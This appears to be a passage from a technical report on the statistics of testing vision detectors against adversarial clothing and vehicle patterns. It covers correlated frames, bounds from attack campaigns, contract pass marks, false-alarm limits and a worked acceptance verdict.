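Two earlier papers from the same group support the estimate of 128 frames for the clothing trial by Zhang and colleagues. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used 32 frames from each of two videos per wearer, or 64 frames a wearer. The rates of 85.94% and 19.27% in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) fit 192 frames, which would be three wearers at 64 each. At the same 64 frames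 each, the two wearers in the trial by Zhang and colleagues would give 128.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two frames of the same wearer. It is 0 if one result gives no information about the other, and 1 if all frames of a wearer have the same result. With k wearers and m frames each, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average is

k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

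The denominator is larger than 1 because each frame shares part of its random variation with the wearer's m − 1 other frames. For ρ = 0.5, it is 1 + 63 × 0.5 = 32.5, and 128 / 32.5 = 3.9. The last column below applies the zero-miss formula to the result, as a rough guide to what 128 frames without a miss would show about new wearers:

| Correlation within a wearer | Equivalent independent trials | Miss rate limit at 95% confidence |
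|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 53% |
| 1 | 2 | 78% |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses language-model tests in which several questions share one passage. It describes the same range as a "sliding scale" between treating the questions in a cluster as fully independent and counting each cluster as one observation.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, because Zhang and colleagues don't report results for each wearer, and two wearers would be too few to estimate it anyway. The formula also assumes that any two frames of the same wearer are equally correlated, as does any model with a single random effect per cluster, according to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026). But two views a few degrees apart probably agree more often than a front and a back view. If each wearer were filmed in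 two videos and only frames from the same video were correlated, the 128 frames would count as about eight trials, still far fewer than 29.

If the correlation between frames is 0.5, even an endless video of one wearer counts as only two independent trials. The team needs 15 wearers, with 64 frames each, to reach 29 independent trials. For vehicles, it needs different trucks, locations and days, and should take the print off and put it back on between passes. The simplest approach is to count each complete pass as one trial and to define a miss in advance, for example as the tracker losing the truck for more than two seconds. Passes on the same truck can still be correlated, so the result applies to other trucks only if the team has tested several.

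If a team does analyze individual frames, ordinary error bars are unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating error bars on simulated clustered data, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave reliable results.

### One pattern and the next attack campaign

Even independent trials measure only how well the tested pattern works, not how likely another attack campaign is to find a better one. The noise-trained detector missed the wearer in 7 of 128 frames when the clothes were made for the undefended detector. If every frame were independent, that result would support a miss rate below about 10% for those clothes at 95% confidence. But clothes made for the noise-trained detector hid the wearer in most frames, and more footage of the first clothes would not have revealed this.

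To measure the second uncertainty, the team has to count campaigns. Suppose a campaign succeeds if its printed pattern pushes the miss rate above the contract limit, and that a new campaign has probability q of succeeding. Five independent campaigns all fail with probability (1 − q)^5. Setting this to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

| Campaigns, all failed | Highest plausible chance that the next one succeeds |
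|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 9.8% |

If each of five patterns went through 29 passes without a miss, the 145 clean passes would support a miss rate of at most about 2% for those five patterns. The chance that a sixth campaign beats the detector could still be as high as 45%, because that estimate rests on only five campaigns.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each campaign has a 10% chance of success, ten independent campaigns have a 65% chance of producing at least one working pattern.

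The calculation is valid only if the next campaign is drawn from the same group as the tested ones, so it applies only to teams with similar skill, time, computing power and access to the detector. An enemy with a hundred times the budget, or one that learns of a better attack next year, is outside that group. The choice of team can also change the result, as it did in the GARD filter test.

Campaigns by the same team are also correlated. If the team's code handles a defense step badly, every campaign that uses the code may fail for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.3, 29 campaigns provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones, and the limit rises from 10% to more than 60%. Restarting the optimizer from different random pixels is easy but should not count as a new campaign. Hiring several teams that use different objectives and methods is better. Campaigns chosen for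 variety aren't a random sample, so the percentage becomes less exact, but if they all fail, that is stronger evidence for the defense than the failure of 29 nearly identical campaigns.

Few buyers will pay for 29 printed campaigns. Five is more realistic, and the acceptance report should then state the 45% limit and each team's budget and level of access. But a single campaign that reliably hides the truck is enough to fail the detector.

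### Choosing the pass marks

The average miss rate is an appropriate measure only when the enemy can't choose the conditions. Suppose a detector misses 2% of trucks in eight combinations of range, angle and light, and 60% in a ninth. The average is 8.4%, which meets a 10% limit, but an enemy who knows about the ninth combination can wait for it. An intruder can often choose to face the camera, and the combined clothes in the clothing trial worked better from the front than on average over a full turn.

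Pooling trials across conditions also weakens the statistics. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* warns that a detection claim may be compromised if the probability of detection varies between trials. Twenty-nine clean passes spread over nine conditions still limit the average miss rate, but each condition gets only about three passes, which limit its own miss rate to no more than 63%. NASA's 29-specimen test avoids this problem by using a single target flaw size.

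Running 29 passes in each of the nine conditions would take 261 passes. It would also be too strict, because a detector with a 2% miss rate throughout would complete them all without a miss only 0.5% of the time. The team can instead use a short pilot to find the worst condition and the strongest pattern, then run most of its passes there. The pilot passes should not count towards the total. The pilot can point to the wrong condition, so a few passes in the others are still worthwhile.

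The contract should limit both the absolute miss rate and the loss against the clean detector. If it limited only the loss, a detector that misses 30% of plain trucks and 32% of patterned ones would pass. Under an absolute limit of 10% alone, a detector whose miss rate rises from 1% to 9% would also pass, although the pattern clearly works. The absolute limit should be the main requirement because the absolute miss rate determines what operators miss.

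The team can test the loss by flying passes in pairs, one with the pattern and one without, under the same conditions. The loss is the share of pairs in which the detector misses only the patterned truck, minus the share in which it misses only the plain one, so it can't exceed the first share. If the detector misses only the patterned truck in none of 29 independent pairs, the first share is below 10% at 95% confidence, and so is the loss.

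A test that counts only misses would pass a detector that reports trucks everywhere. Koshti and colleagues likewise point out that an inspector who calls everything a flaw detects 100% of flaws. NASA lets each program set its own limit on false alarms, and the guidebook's example is 1% at 95% confidence. Meeting that limit with yes-or-no trials takes 299 empty scenes without a false alarm, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Gilliam and colleagues note that the limits for misses and false alarms can differ, and that the one for false alarms often has to be stricter.

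For continuous video, a limit on false alarms per hour is more useful. If false alarms occur independently at a rate r, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT), which is about 0.05 when r = 3/T. Thirty hours without a false alarm therefore support a rate below one per ten hours. The team must use the same confidence threshold as in the miss tests, because lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms.

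### A worked verdict

Suppose a contract sets the four limits below, each at 95% confidence. Five teams each make a pattern, and a pilot test identifies the strongest pattern and the worst condition. The test team decides in advance to allow one miss, then flies 46 pairs of passes using several trucks and records 30 hours of video without trucks.

| Requirement | Result | Limit supported | Verdict |
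|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% with the pattern | 1 miss in 46 passes | 9.9% | Pass |
| Loss below 10 percentage points | 1 pair in 46 with only the patterned truck missed | 9.9 points | Pass |
| Fewer than one false alarm per ten hours | None in 30 hours | 0.1 per hour | Pass |
| Chance that a comparable campaign succeeds below 20% | 0 of 5 campaigns succeeded | 45% | Not shown |

The 92 passes take a little over 15 hours at ten minutes each. The fourth row assumes that the pilot ranked the patterns correctly, so that the four weaker ones would also have met the miss limit. To support a 20% limit, the buyer would need nine more campaigns, and all of them would have to fail. It could instead accept the 45% limit and restrict the detector to uses where people also watch the unfiltered video. A second miss in the 46 passes would have changed the first verdict to "not shown", and the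 team could not have changed it back by flying 15 more passes to reach 61.
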